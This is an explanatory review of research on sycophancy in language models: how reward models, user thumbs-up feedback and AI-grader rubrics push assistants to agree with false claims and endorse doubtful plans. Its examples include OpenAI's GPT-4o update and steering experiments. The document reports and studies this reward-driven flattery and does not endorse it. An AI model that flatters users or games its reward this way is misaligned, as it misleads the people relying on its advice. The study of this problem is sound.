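Suppose every answer to the claim about Sydney either agrees with it or corrects it. Raters can show whether they like agreement only by comparing a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind. Comparing two answers of the same kind can only show other preferences, such as which agreeing answer has the better checklist or which correction is kinder. Mixed pairs are therefore the only source of a reward gap, which is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones.

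If the models that write the answers nearly always support the user's plan, raters seldom get the chance to choose an objection. The reward model could then have too little data on objections to plans and have to estimate their scores from other kinds of messages.

The bias measure B is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap equals B if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and can give any answer any score. Under these conditions, if raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons for every mixed pair, B and the reward gap are both about 0.2.

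Real choices fit the formula only roughly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers and inconsistent preferences in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07, so the reward model learns the opposite of the raters' bias. They also prove a limit on how far the two can drift apart:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting raters' choices on mixed pairs, and every real or predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities run from 10% to 90% and B is 0.2, the formula guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. The theory is therefore most reliable when raters have a strong bias, but the audits mostly found slight biases.

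### Why winning most comparisons may not be enough

Because B averages log-odds and not wins, a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow victories. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers simply accept that Sydney is the capital, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth gives directions to Australia's Parliament House on Sydney Harbour, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the absurd one, which gives

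B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09.

Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons but gets the lower average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins nearly every comparison, because log-odds have no lower limit as a probability approaches zero. An audit that counts wins can therefore get the direction of the reward gap wrong.

### From scores to behavior

The ideal form of training described earlier weights each answer by e^(s/λ), where s is its score. It is convenient to write β for 1/λ, which makes the weight e^(βs), and to call β the optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues show that the share of answers that agree then changes by

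change = Cov(A, e^(βs)) / Z.

A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and Z is the average weight of the starting model's answers. The covariance, Cov, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. Since A has only two values, the formula can also take this form:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is how often the starting model agrees, m₁ is the average weight of its agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of its correcting answers. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost never or almost always agrees. A model that reliably gives the correct capital of Australia produces few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

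When the pressure β is low, e^(βs) is close to 1 + βs, so the reward gap alone determines the direction of the change. As β rises, the highest-scoring answers have more influence on the result. In the Parliament House example, the negative gap reduces agreement only while β is below about 0.1. If the starting model agrees half the time, training at β = 1 raises its agreement to 57%, because it can discard the absurd answers and keep the plausible ones.

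A few high-scoring corrections can also reverse the effect of training on agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth, which is exceptionally clear and kind, scores 3. A model that starts at 50% agreement rises to 55% at a pressure of 0.5 but falls to 15% at a pressure of 2. Training harder may therefore help a developer who can include a few excellent corrections among the answers.

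Best-of-N sampling follows the same pattern, with an answer's rank in place of its weight:

change = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, only the highest-scoring answers matter, and agreement increases if too many of them agree.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the reward model gives all agreeing answers to a message one score and all correcting answers another. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the gap between the two scores is about 0.2. At a pressure of 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7.

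The starting model accepts a particular false claim 2% of the time and endorses a particular doubtful plan 50% of the time. In the last column, every correction or objection has 0.4 added to its score as a reward for accuracy, so agreeing scores 0.2 lower than disagreeing instead of 0.2 higher.

| Message | Before training | After training, gap of 0.2 | After training, with accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
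| False claim | 2% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Doubtful plan | 50% | 73% | 27% |

Raters have the same preference in both rows and the training is equally strong, but support for the plan rises by 23 percentage points while acceptance of the false claim rises by only 3. Even that 3-point rise means the model repeats the falsehood more than twice as often as before.

The accuracy reward reverses both changes, but raters often can't supply it for a plan.

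The example suggests that facts have two protections that plans often lack: the model may already know the answer, and raters can check it. This is an inference from the theory, because Shapira and colleagues proved their sycophancy results for false beliefs and did not compare claims with plans.

The first protection can also fail. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models that had learned from example answers but had not yet trained on preferences. When users disputed a correct answer, with objections ranging from simple disagreement to an argument with a citation, the models switched to a wrong one between 51% and 61% of the time. Even on a question of fact, a model under this kind of pushback starts near the middle of the scale, where training has the most room to move it.

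The covariance formula holds for any property of an answer that someone can score, so it also applies if A is 1 when an answer endorses a plan. But the formula doesn't determine whether an increase in A is bad. For claims, Shapira and colleagues settle this by considering only messages in which the user's belief is false. The equivalent for decisions would be to consider only messages in which a good adviser would object, given the facts, the user's wishes and the effects on other people. If the plans in the second row were sound, the rise from 50% to 73% would be an improvement.

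### Gaps in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and tentatively guesses that it does. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's earlier answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt. For 64 of them, it was told to support the user's view without admitting that the view could be wrong. For the other 64, it was told to put accuracy first and correct the user. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all the answers.

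The three reward models usually favored the correction, but on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the mistake had the higher average score. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

Some of this may reflect style, because the instruction to support the user probably also produced more encouraging and confident answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. Not every prompt contained a real falsehood; one was the question "What is your favorite color?" with blue as the suggested answer.

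The reward models were also fairly small, but the problem persists in newer ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that then led a standard ranking of reward models, and still found sycophancy.

To test whether the gaps predict behavior, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap. They then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, which answered without instructions to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one.

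The theory predicts this result, but the test was not very demanding. The same reward model produced the gaps and selected the answers, so one would expect the two to match. The new finding is that gaps measured on answers written to specification also hold for answers that another model writes freely.

The researchers also compared the second model with an existing version of it trained with reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. Since most prompts had a negative gap, the increase may have come from large shifts on a minority of them or from something else in that model's training.

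### An early test with mixed results

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had already optimized answers against a commercial reward model, the one used to train Claude 2. People had supplied its training judgments on helpfulness, and an AI model had supplied those on harmlessness. The researchers used three tests of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy: the assistant judges an argument more favorably when the user says they like it.
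- Answer sycophancy: the assistant's answer to a factual question shifts towards the user's guess.
- Mimicry sycophancy: the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the assistant repeats the error.

The researchers used best-of-N sampling to choose among up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model trained only to be helpful. Choosing from more answers reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy but increased feedback sycophancy, as Papadatos and Freedman (2024) note in their summary of the results in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy both increased, and the researchers reported no such increase for answer sycophancy.

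The same reward model reduced mimicry in one procedure and was used in another that increased it. The covariance formula is consistent with both results because it depends on the answers the starting model gives as well as their scores. The two procedures used different starting models and mixtures of prompts.

The results fit the idea that training amplifies support more easily when there is no correct answer to check against. Feedback on arguments, which has no such answer, became more sycophantic under both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, whereas factual answers improved under best-of-N sampling. But reinforcement learning made mimicry worse, even though the poem's author is easy to look up.

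Even where the reward model reduced sycophancy, it could have reduced it further. Sharma and colleagues made a second version by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Selecting with this version gave less sycophantic results than the original did on all three tests.

For each misconception in their earlier set, they also sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to defend the falsehood. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model still picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would still have picked one about 25% of the time, because for some misconceptions none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

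### How much preference training adds

Even if the theory is right about the direction of the change, its size is a separate question. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three families of open models at each stage of training. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers when users pushed back, whether the models sided with users' stated opinions, and how often the models validated users, hedged or accepted users' framing. The table gives scores from just before and after training on preferences.

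| Sycophancy score, before → after | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validating, hedging and accepting framing | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, either the first training on ordinary text or learning to imitate example answers. In the OLMo family, the largest later increase came after preference training, when reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results raised agreement with opinions by another 11.7 points.

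These results limit what the theory can explain, but they don't contradict it. A model that already sides with users 92% of the time can't do so much more often, and the formula also gives a small change at that rate. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three families' data, the preferred answers had more of an internal pattern linked to sycophancy than the rejected ones did. Preference data may therefore push models towards agreement, but too weakly to show up consistently after training.

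On average, preference training lowered the factual score by 2.6 points and left the social score almost unchanged. We would expect this difference if raters can reward accuracy on facts but not on personal matters. But it could easily be due to chance, because there were only three model families and the factual score rose in one of them. Another limitation is that the social score measures manner and framing more than endorsement of a decision.

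All three model families were trained directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. A developer that applies more training pressure could see a larger effect. In their experiment with AI judges, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave some judges rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and gave others rubrics that emphasized the opposite. Models trained with the first kind agreed inappropriately more often, and the difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000.

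### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that follows directly from the formula. The developer subtracts a penalty, c, from the score of every answer that agrees with a false claim. This shrinks the average weight of the agreeing answers from m₁ to e^(−βc) × m₁. Training leaves the rate of agreement where it started if the two groups then have equal average weights:

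e^(−βc) × m₁ = m₀, and therefore c = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is already no larger than m₀, training won't increase agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the worked example before the accuracy reward, we can set the score of a correction to 0 and the score of an agreeing answer to 0.2. At a pressure of 5, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is e^(5 × 0.2), or e. The penalty is then (1/5) × ln(e) = 0.2, which equals the reward gap. When scores vary within each group, the right penalty also depends on the pressure.

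Shapira and colleagues prove that, of the corrections that could stop agreement from rising, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It lowers the reward for every agreeing answer to a message by the same amount, so a clear one can still score higher than a confusing one. But it only prevents an increase. In the example, agreement with the false claim stays at 2% and with the doubtful plan at 50%, so an assistant that endorsed too many plans before training would still do so afterward.

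Calculating a separate penalty for every message would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new messages. A developer could instead use one penalty for all false claims. This would keep agreement from rising on average, but it would still rise on some messages and fall on others.

In similar earlier work, Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to give each answer a sycophancy score. They subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward, then used best-of-N sampling to choose feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As N grew to 32, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less under the penalized one.

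This shows that a penalty can work, at least for feedback on poems. However, the probe has to keep working as the assistant changes, and training may produce sycophantic answers that the probe doesn't detect. Fein and colleagues also found that sycophancy was hard to reduce with a related method, which removes a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, although this method did reduce biases about length and expressions of uncertainty.

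### Finding the messages that need it

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive requires judging both whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is false. An AI judge can attempt to detect agreement with plans as well as claims, though subtle approval is easy to miss. For many claims, an answer key or a search can show whether the claim is false. Without that check, the penalty would also lower the score of an answer that agrees with a user who correctly says Canberra is the capital of Australia.

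Advice about a plan can't be checked against a correct answer. Penalizing all support would discourage an assistant from telling the nurse with a signed contract and a place to live to take the better job. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use several substitutes for a correct answer to train and test models on personal advice.

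| Substitute for "false" | How the models did before correction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A Reddit community decided that the user was in the wrong | Took the user's side in 75.0% of cases | Covers past conflicts that strangers have judged |
| The user states an intention to cause harm | Endorsed 34.4% of the actions | Misses plans that are unwise but not malicious |
| Models endorse users more often than human advisers do | Differed from the human rate by 17.8 percentage points | Doesn't identify which plans are bad |

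For training, they use another substitute and test whether the people affected would accept the answer. The model lists these people, plays each of them in turn and rejects any answer that one of them would veto. In the café example, the brother who guaranteed the lease might veto an answer that praises the plan without mentioning his risk. But the veto depends on the model's prediction of what he would say, and it helps little when the woman is risking only her own savings.

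Instead of judging the plan, a developer could penalize answers that change with the user's opinion. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, detect such answers with the counterfactual test. Penalizing them made the trained models less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training. But whether the café plan is good for the woman depends partly on her wish to leave her office job, so sound advice should change if she removes that wish from her message.

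## When the grader is the user or another AI model

Developers can replace the paid rater with the people who use the assistant, or with another AI model that scores its answers. The woman planning the café wrote that Sydney is Australia's capital because she believes it, and she wants the café to succeed. An answer that agrees with her suits both her belief and her hopes, whereas a paid rater might share neither. An AI grader has no stake in the café and can almost certainly identify Australia's capital, but its scores depend on the instructions it receives.

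### One answer and one click

Most live feedback, such as a thumbs-up, rates a single answer. A rater comparing two answers may see Canberra mentioned in one and check the claim, but a user who sees only the agreeing answer doesn't get that cue. She may click thumbs-up because she liked the checklist of permits, but her click also rewards the false claim.

A developer can turn clicks into a reward by training a model to predict how likely a user is to react well to an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart emoji that users can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers received a heart, so a small minority of reactions shaped the reward.

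The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a randomized test with real users, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and too much weight on hearts could make the model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

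This is good evidence that live reactions can make an assistant warmer, but the researchers didn't measure how often it accepted false claims or endorsed plans. They found that the heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom react well to a refusal. It could score objections to a plan too low for the same reason.

Trained annotators can favor a positive tone, just as live users do. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They considered user reactions too noisy for the main reward and relied on trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The share of replies with positive sentiment still rose from about 45% to 60%.

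### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

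According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

For example, suppose the main reward scores a careful objection to the café plan 0.3 higher than an endorsement, while the thumbs reward scores the endorsement 0.6 higher than the objection. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the objection leads by 0.12 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.6). At 40%, the endorsement leads by 0.06, even though the main reward's scores haven't changed.

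OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, which persuaded the company to release it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up clicks was likely to do well whether or not its advice was good.

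OpenAI lists the failures as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". These are mostly failures of support, and none is a wrong answer to a factual question. OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, so the model had more decisions to support. But OpenAI did not publish a count of failures by type, and users may have noticed extravagant support more easily than quiet agreement with their mistakes. Factual agreement could therefore have risen without attracting attention.

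It is also unclear from this episode how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by placing a short user profile directly before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. An assistant that remembers more about its users could therefore become more agreeable even if its reward stayed the same.

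### Ratings before and after regret

A user may think less of an answer once she has acted on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in conversations with Claude. They studied "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, the assistant might confirm that a user's colleagues are plotting against her, declare her partner "toxic", or write a breakup message that she sends word for word.

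Severe cases are rare. Anthropic, which did the research with outside academics, estimates that they occur in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analyzed 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The table compares that rate with the rates for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm and for those in which the user's words suggested that the harm had happened.

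| What the conversation could distort | Rating when the potential was there | Rating when the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The definitions partly explain the lower ratings for value judgments and actions. The researchers counted a distorted action only if the user had acted on the assistant's influence and then expressed regret, resentment or a sense that the action wasn't really theirs. They had a similar rule for value judgments. People who regret following advice will naturally rate it poorly. For beliefs, it was enough that the user had become convinced of something false, so most of these users had no reason to complain.

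Even so, the table suggests that live ratings weaken the usual advantage of factual claims, because a user who believes a false claim may never check it. She is more likely to find out how her plan turns out, but regretting it can affect her rating only if she hasn't rated the response yet.

The three categories don't correspond exactly to factual agreement and decision support. Conversations that risked distorting beliefs most often did so by validating what the user already thought, but those beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, which nobody can look up. The category for actions mainly covers people who let the assistant decide or write for them, rather than people whose existing plans it supported.

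The ratings also don't show that people preferred the distorting answers to better ones, because nobody saw an alternative. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't arise just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

### Do reward models learn the same preference?

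The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used AI to help write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each one, and the researchers used best-of-N sampling to select the reply the reward model scored highest. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones.

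This reward model therefore didn't show the strong preference for disempowering replies that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might suggest, perhaps because it was also trained on honesty and harmlessness. But it didn't correct the problem either. The share of disempowering replies fell when the researchers replaced the reward model with a selector that avoided such replies whenever possible.

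It is less clear that the share should have fallen as far as possible. Directly answering a user's request for a value judgment counted as disempowering, while sending the question back to the user did not. By that standard, telling the nurse with a signed contract to take the better job might count against the assistant. The AI model that labeled the replies also sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". The published result combines beliefs, value judgments and actions, so it doesn't show whether the reward model was better at rejecting false claims than bad decisions.

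### How "supportive" became "validate their views"

An AI grader often scores answers against a rubric, a written description of a good answer. The rubric can give courtesy priority over correction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose audit of preference datasets appears above, tested this by searching for risky values. An AI model rated 3,602 values and groups of values, from a catalog based on real conversations with AI, on how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a grader gave it too much weight. For the 200 rated most likely to do so, the model then compared sycophantic and appropriate answers in 20 situations and predicted which a grader devoted to that value would choose. From the 50 highest-scoring values, the researchers picked 20 that covered different kinds of risk, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness.

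Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing it and one emphasizing its opposite. The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness favored answers that "validate" the user's views and avoid expressing doubt, and penalized answers that "challenge the user's position".

Supporting someone can mean being kind, offering practical help or taking their side, and this rubric included taking their side. It therefore rewarded agreement on facts as well as support for decisions. A warm answer that corrects the claim about Sydney and questions the café's budget would lose marks for each, while an answer that agrees about the capital and praises the plan would score well.

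The researchers used the rubrics to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps. For each message, the model wrote eight answers and another AI model scored them from 1 to 5. Training then made answers more or less likely according to how they compared with the rest of their group:

push = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the eight café answers endorse the plan and score 5, while the other four object and score 4. The average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the endorsements get a push of +1 and the objections a push of −1. If the objections had scored only 1, the pushes would be the same. So a rubric that slightly favors endorsement can produce as large a push as one that strongly favors it, as long as the scores don't differ for any other reason.

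After training, the researchers tested the models on more than 3,000 messages with claims that called for different degrees of agreement. Models trained with the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for a neutral one. About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from the emphasized rubrics increasing agreement, and the rest from their opposites reducing it. All 20 values showed a difference in the same direction. These were the largest:

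| Value | What its rubric favored | Difference in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Validating the user's views and avoiding doubt | +5.98 |
| Narrative integrity | Accepting the user's framing | +4.66 |
| Social harmony | Avoiding contentious corrections, even of factual mistakes | +3.97 |
| Responsiveness | Agreeing with the user's framing, without caveats or unrequested corrections | +3.73 |
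| User compliance | Agreeing with the user's positions and never pushing back | +3.73 |

With about 3,300 messages per model, each difference has a margin of error of roughly two points, so the order of the values matters less than the overall pattern. Supportiveness, for example, may not be riskier than an outright instruction to comply.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing self-expression or context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it. The context-awareness rubric favored answers that fit the user's "evident worldview", whereas the clinical precision rubric favored accuracy over reassurance. AI grading therefore doesn't inherently favor agreement, and the wording of the rubric can increase or reduce it.

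The experiment used one small model and one training method, and several of the rubrics were more extreme than a careful developer would write. Its results show that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens in commercial assistants. The main figures combine test messages about factual claims, moral questions, and users' opinions of themselves and their work, so we can't tell whether the supportiveness rubric increased factual agreement more than support for decisions.

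### Which preference each grader strengthens

Training on live user feedback probably makes models more supportive of users' decisions, but the evidence is indirect. Users trust supportive answers and rate them highly in experiments, and most of the failures OpenAI described involved this kind of support. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and Han and colleagues, who changed only the weight on hearts, measured tone rather than endorsement of decisions.

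The case that live feedback strengthens agreement on facts is weaker. It rests mainly on the argument that users believe their own mistakes, and on the favorable ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs. Nobody has trained one assistant on live users' ratings and another on paid raters' choices, then compared how often each accepts a false claim or endorses a bad plan.

Firm evidence shows that an AI grader's rubric can strengthen inappropriate agreement, at least in a small model, but there is no firm evidence that it affects the preference for agreement on facts and the preference for support for decisions differently. A developer can change a rubric much more easily than users' wishes. For the claim about Sydney, the developer could add the correct answer to the rubric and tell the grader to penalize any reply that contradicts it, but the café plan has no correct answer to add.

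## Whether these are two pressures or one

If factual agreement and decision support come from separate pressures, a developer has to measure and correct each of them. If both come from one learned aim of pleasing the user, weakening that aim should reduce both. The argument for two pressures has four premises:

1. The two behaviors occur apart.
2. Raters reward them for different reasons.
3. They move separately inside models.
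4. Correcting one does not correct the other.

The one-aim view is simpler, and face theory explains why it might be true. A model that has learned to protect users' self-image would avoid both correcting the woman's claim about Sydney and questioning her decision about the café. "Aim" here means a general tendency, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a goal.

A single aim, such as pleasing users, could still produce two behaviors that look different. Suppose that agreeing with a false claim and endorsing a doubtful plan please users equally, but raters can check only the claim. In the worked example above, rewarding accuracy on claims alone would reduce agreement with the falsehood while support for the plan still rose. Two kinds of biased rating could also teach a model a single habit of siding with users. Differences in behavior therefore can't show whether there are two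 pressures or one without evidence from inside models and from attempts to correct the behaviors.

### Behaviors that occur apart

A model can accept a false claim and still oppose the plan built on it in the same answer, as with the man who misread his shop's sales. Models that agree more on facts also may not be more supportive of decisions. Cheng and colleagues compared their *ELEPHANT* scores with earlier tests on facts and found little correspondence. The smaller of two Llama models gave in on facts about twice as often as the larger one, but the two scored similarly on social sycophancy. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model also reduced factual sycophancy while increasing biased feedback.

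A model that scores well on facts may therefore still score poorly on personal questions. But these comparisons sometimes involve different versions of a model, and *ELEPHANT* mostly measures manner and framing, so they provide little evidence about decisions.

### Personal details as a source of agreement

Stronger evidence would come from something that changes one behavior but not the other, and information about the user may do this. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models the same questions with and without a persona, which was a short description of an invented user's age, work, education and personality. Another model then judged which of the two answers showed more of a given quality. If the persona had no effect, it should choose the personalized answer 50% of the time.

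| How often the personalized answer showed more of it | Personal advice | Reddit disputes where the user was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging or deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

On personal advice, the persona made answers more validating and less direct, but also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. Models often questioned it by explaining the problem in terms of the user's personality, which isn't the same as objecting to a plan. In debates, by contrast, when a user agreed or disagreed with a position the model had taken, the personalized reply was the one more open to the user's opinion 70.4% of the time. In a check on one model, replacing the persona with neutral text had no such effect.

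The same study comes close to comparing plans with facts. In 250 scenarios, a user had a long-term goal and an immediate preference that worked against it, such as wanting to avoid injury but preferring extreme workouts. Over ten rounds of pressure, the model increasingly sided with the immediate preference. A persona alone made no significant difference, but arguments drawn from the user's supposed personal experience made the model give way more often. On factual exam questions, personal details did not systematically increase sycophancy, and the model changed its answers in response to the user's challenge instead. In the goal test, one model played both sides of the conversation, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

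The user profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested had a broader effect. They raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across the 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A long earlier conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, while long conversations that revealed a persona raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the persona belonged to a different user. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

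Both studies changed only the text given to a finished model, so they identify a source of agreement outside preference data. But preference data could still be a cause, because training on it may have made the models responsive to personal details. The 6.97-point average comes from the same mixed set of test messages as the rubric experiment, so it can't show whether a profile increases one kind of agreement more than another.

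### Different reasons for a high rating

Raters may reward false claims because they already believe them or find the response persuasive, and may reward support for plans because they respect the user's right to choose. But courtesy can motivate both. A rater who thinks it unkind to correct the woman about Sydney may find it equally unkind to doubt her business.

An experiment suggests that sycophantic answers persuade people for different reasons than they please them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts drove this change, while validation drove the effect on how much people enjoyed the conversation.

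If enjoyment influences ratings, raters would reward validation directly, but they would need another reason to reward one-sided facts, such as finding them convincing. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so a rater might also pick a one-sided answer because it seems fairer.

These ingredients can appear in answers about both claims and plans. An answer could support the café with one-sided facts, by listing only cafés that succeeded, or it could repeat the mistake about Sydney while complimenting the woman on her research. The experiment therefore supports the idea that raters have several reasons for favoring sycophantic answers, but it doesn't show that some of those reasons apply to facts and others to decisions. To show that, researchers would have to give the same raters both false claims and doubtful plans and find out why they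 chose as they did.

### Agreement and praise inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues used these to look for separate internal patterns behind three behaviors: agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise of the user. For each behavior, they averaged the activations from answers that showed it and subtracted the average from answers that did not:

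w = average h (behavior present) − average h (behavior absent)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and w is a direction from answers without the behavior towards answers with it.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 meaning they coincide and 0 meaning they are unrelated. In early layers, the direction for agreeing with true claims and the direction for agreeing with false claims had a similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to either of the others stayed below 0.2 throughout.

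A direction could accompany a behavior without affecting it, so the researchers also added each direction to the activations while the model was answering:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. If the three behaviors shared one mechanism, pushing on one should change the others. The table gives the average change in the targeted behavior, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the others in brackets.

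| Behavior pushed | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Agreement with true claims | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The side effects were small, with the partial exception of praise in the Llama model. This counts against the simplest version of the one-aim view, in which a general tendency to agree produces both true and false agreement. The activations differ depending on whether the model would otherwise have accepted or rejected the claim it is repeating.

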